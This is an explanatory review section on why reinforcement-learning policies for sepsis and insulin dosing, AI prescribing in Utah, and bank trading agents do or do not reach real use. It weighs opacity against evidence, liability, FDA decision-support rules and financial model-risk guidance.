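Reviews of the field list many obstacles to adoption. Gao and colleagues name limited explainability alongside fragmented data, too few prospective tests, poor fit with hospital routines, lack of training and unsettled regulation. *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine* adds the cost of computing and the work of connecting a policy to hospital IT systems. These lists don't show which obstacle matters most, so the history of particular systems is more informative.

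### The AI Clinician after 2018

After publishing the AI Clinician, its developers at Imperial College London won public funding to test it in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In December 2021 they received approval for *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, a test on British patient records. A month later an ethics committee gave a favourable opinion on *AI Clinician XP1*, a study in "shadow mode", in which the software would make recommendations for current patients that the doctors on duty would not see. The study's registration, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a target of only 15 patients.

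The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would put the software on bedside computers in four intensive care units. It was to include 64 participants, doctors and patients combined, and prepare for a large randomised trial. The study was due to finish in June 2023. Imperial last updated the registration in February 2023, and the study's status is now "unknown".

Neither the shadow-mode nor the bedside registration includes results, and the entry for the test on British records links to no publications. The developers have published simulations and interviews, but those cannot show whether the system helps patients. The public records also include no reason for the lack of results. The AI Clinician is therefore weak evidence that opacity keeps policies out of hospitals, although researchers often use it as an example.

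Opacity bothered the London doctors and nurses whom Micocci and colleagues interviewed. They wanted a clear rationale for the system's advice, and a senior nurse could not understand why it recommended continuing a small dose of vasopressor after the patient's blood pressure had reached its target. The interviews also revealed practical limits that a clear explanation would not change. Ordinary wards do not give vasopressors, and only experienced nurses may adjust them, within limits that a doctor has prescribed.

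### A safety case based on dangerous doses

The developers also tried to show that the AI Clinician was safe without explaining its recommendations. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazardous decisions and uses American hospital records to count how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them.

| Hazardous decision | Times a patient was at risk | How often doctors made it |
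|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid despite very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician made three of these four hazardous decisions less often than doctors did. For the fourth, withholding fluid from patients who seemed to need it, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, while the original system would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

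The retrained system therefore made 12 per cent fewer hazardous decisions than doctors, but it still made one at about 1.9 per cent of decision points. A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. If survival still scores +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty offsets a 15-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival, so the policy will accept one penalty whenever it estimates that the hazardous dose improves the patient's chances by more than that. Zhao warns against relying on large penalties alone to enforce strict clinical limits, because the policy can trade them against other rewards. A separate program that blocked the doses would enforce the limits every time.

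Such a program could also block a sensible decision. Festor and colleagues used Shapley values to find out when doctors, not the AI, made hazardous decisions. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, so they may have had good reasons that the four definitions ignored.

### Too little evidence of benefit

Another reason for hospitals to hesitate is that few trials show a benefit to patients. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for randomised trials of software meant to influence decisions in real time. They found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other decision software. In eight trials, the software improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting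 worse, but it reduced deaths in only two. Those two tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system, so neither shows that software can choose treatments well.

The evidence for treatment policies comes mostly from past data. Zhao writes that healthcare reinforcement learning has produced many policies but little evidence from using them, and that acute-care papers commonly rely on one or two databases. Even if a hospital could follow every step of a sepsis policy's reasoning, it would still not know whether the policy saves lives.

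### Insulin doses that doctors accepted

Insulin dosing shows how far an opaque policy can get when researchers can test it quickly. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China. One neural network predicted how a patient's blood sugar would respond to a dose, and another learned to choose doses by trying them against those predictions and by imitating doctors.

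In a bedside study, specialists reviewed 40 of the policy's treatment plans twice, at least two weeks apart. They adopted 77.5 per cent in the second review, nearly a third more than in the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust, though familiarity with the cases may have contributed. In a later trial with 16 patients, doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations. The patients' average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre over five days, but the trial had no control group, so other hospital care may have caused some of the improvement.

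A stronger trial tested a related AI system, which its developers do not describe as reinforcement learning. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients to receive doses from the system or from senior specialists. Blood sugar was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with the system and 73.6 per cent with the specialists. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out the system being more than 6 percentage points worse, as it was designed to do. Doctors reviewed the recommendations each morning and adopted 752 of 760 (99 per cent). The trial required them to base doses on the recommendations, so doctors elsewhere may not adopt as many.

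The sepsis and insulin policies both rely on calculations that doctors cannot follow, but the insulin policy is much easier to test. Nurses measure blood sugar several times a day, and specialists agree on a target range. Ying and colleagues could therefore get a useful answer from 149 patients in five days, while a trial of whether a sepsis policy saves lives would need thousands of patients.

Some neural networks deliver insulin without a doctor's approval. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin et al., 2026) describes an experimental artificial pancreas whose neural network imitates an established dosing algorithm. In 20-hour sessions at a hotel, the network kept patients' blood sugar in range 86 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the original algorithm. Given the same inputs,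 their doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units of insulin an hour. The researchers still wanted a separate safety system to supervise the network, because nobody could inspect its reasoning directly.

Rodrigues and colleagues' review also includes a trial of an insulin calculator that adapts doses by comparing each meal with past cases. This method is easier to understand in principle than a neural network, but patients accepted only 78.7 per cent of the calculator's doses, compared with 93.5 per cent from an ordinary calculator. The adaptive calculator did not improve their blood sugar. People can evidently reject a system for reasons other than the opacity of a neural network.

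### Workflow and liability

A policy can also help by getting someone to act more often. In another trial in the same review, a voice assistant used dosing rules that clinicians had approved. Patients at home reported their blood sugar and received an average of 7.3 dose changes over eight weeks, compared with 1.6 under ordinary care. By the end, 81 per cent had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25 per cent of the other group. Clinicians could easily approve the rules because they were readable, but much of the benefit probably came from the frequent dose changes.

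Liability is harder to separate from opacity. A doctor who harms a patient with an unusual dose may have to justify it, and "the computer recommended it" is a poor defence without evidence that the computer was right. A doctor who ignores good advice could also face questions, but negligence depends on whether the doctor acted reasonably, not on whether the software does better on average. An explanation of the recommendation could help the doctor's defence, as could a large trial showing that patients do better when doctors follow the software's advice.

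### When American law asks for a reviewable basis

In the United States, opacity can make a system harder to bring to market. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers of that software do not have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

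The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the other three: the software must display or analyse medical information, support or advise a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when treating a patient.

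The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made the first revision without asking for public comment. Its commissioner presented the changes as promoting AI innovation, although the guidance did not specifically mention AI.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by disclosing the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and how they developed and validated the algorithm. A developer could disclose all this about a neural network without giving a doctor the reason for a particular patient's dose, so it is uncertain whether these disclosures would be enough for an opaque policy to meet the criterion.

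Urgency makes the exemption harder to get. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how quickly a professional must decide and how automated the software is when judging whether the professional can independently review its advice. A doctor whose patient's blood pressure is collapsing has little time to review anything, so a sepsis policy might fail the test even with a good explanation. A policy that reads electrocardiograms could not qualify at all.

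Software that fails the test can still be sold to hospitals, but the FDA regulates it as a device, as it does the stroke-detection products. The law therefore gives developers an incentive to provide reasons that can be reviewed, but does not require them for every product sold.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is letting an AI prescribe acne treatments, where mistakes do little harm, before anyone knows how well it will perform in practice. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then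 checks a weekly sample.

These safeguards rely on limits and reviews rather than explanations. If the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. That rate might be acceptable for acne creams, which patients can usually stop using if they cause irritation, but not for vasopressors.

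### Trading agents in live use

Financial firms already use reinforcement learning outside research, most visibly to execute orders, as Royal Bank of Canada does with Aiden. The Financial Times reported in 2017 that JPMorgan was using an AI program, LOXM, to execute client orders in European shares. In *Idiosyncrasies and Challenges of Data Driven Learning in Electronic Trading* (2018), Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues at JPMorgan wrote that the bank was running its second generation of a reinforcement learning system for placing orders. The system's policy could choose only from a bounded set of actions.

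Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the banks, which have little reason to publish failures. The banks' use of the systems shows that opacity did not prevent adoption, but it does not show how much money the agents save. The agents that Go, Espana, Liu and their colleagues built are research prototypes that have traded only on historical prices or in simulated markets.

Regulators mostly try to limit the damage a trading program can do. Since 2010, American rules have required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed set limits or look like errors. European rules require firms to test their algorithms, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but nobody has to give a reason for each trade.

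Readable code can need such limits just as much. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Engineers could read every line of the program but did not find the fault in time.

### Models that a bank cannot explain

Banks also have to control the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on this "model risk". They told American banks to check whether a model's design is sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happens. They also said that people who understand the model and are independent of its developers should be able to challenge it.

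An opaque model's design is difficult to check, but the guidance did not rule out such models. Banks were already buying models whose sellers would not reveal the code. For these, the guidance suggested relying more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and on comparing the model with others. A bank can use both methods on a neural network.

The Financial Stability Institute supports financial supervisors around the world. In its paper *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues found that model-risk rules rarely mention explainability, but often imply it by requiring banks to document and validate their models. They also warned that explanation methods such as Shapley values can be inaccurate or unstable. They suggested that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risk, and could limit the use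 of such models in calculating how much capital banks must hold.

Many UK financial firms use AI they do not fully understand. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI. Only 34 per cent said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 per cent reported a partial understanding, often because another company had built it. Firms named data protection as the largest regulatory constraint on using AI, and the safety, security and robustness of models as the largest non-regulatory constraint. Only 2 per cent of reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so firms seem much less willing to let AI act alone than to use it without fully understanding it.

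### Why the two fields differ

The table compares the main uses on four points that affect how much freedom an agent gets.

| Use | When results appear | Can someone undo a mistake? | Who bears the loss? | Who approves each action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis dosing | Blood pressure in minutes, survival in weeks | Often not | Patient | Doctor |
| Insulin dosing in hospital | Hours | Usually, if staff notice in time | Patient | Doctor |
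| Acne prescriptions in Utah | Weeks | Usually | Patient | Doctor, for the first 100 patients |
| Order execution | Minutes to hours | No, but losses per order are usually small | Client | Usually nobody, within set limits |
| Portfolio management | Years | Only by trading again at a new price | Investors | Depends on the firm |

The speed of feedback seems to explain adoption better than whether the field is medicine or finance. Banks have used reinforcement learning for order execution, where they can compare thousands of results within weeks. There is much less public evidence of it running whole portfolios, where it takes decades to tell skill from luck. Similarly, reinforcement learning has advanced further in insulin dosing than in sepsis dosing.

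A bank can also accept a bad result on one order if the agent saves money on the next thousand, whereas a hospital cannot make up for one patient's death by treating others better. This gives doctors more cause to approve each dose, and to want reasons when they do.

Limits and gradual increases in authority can replace some of those reasons, but only when reviewers can recognise a mistake. A physician can usually judge whether an acne treatment suits a patient, but nobody knows the best vasopressor dose for a particular patient with sepsis. A hospital that copied Utah's approach could therefore have a doctor approve the first 100 patients' doses and learn only that they looked reasonable.
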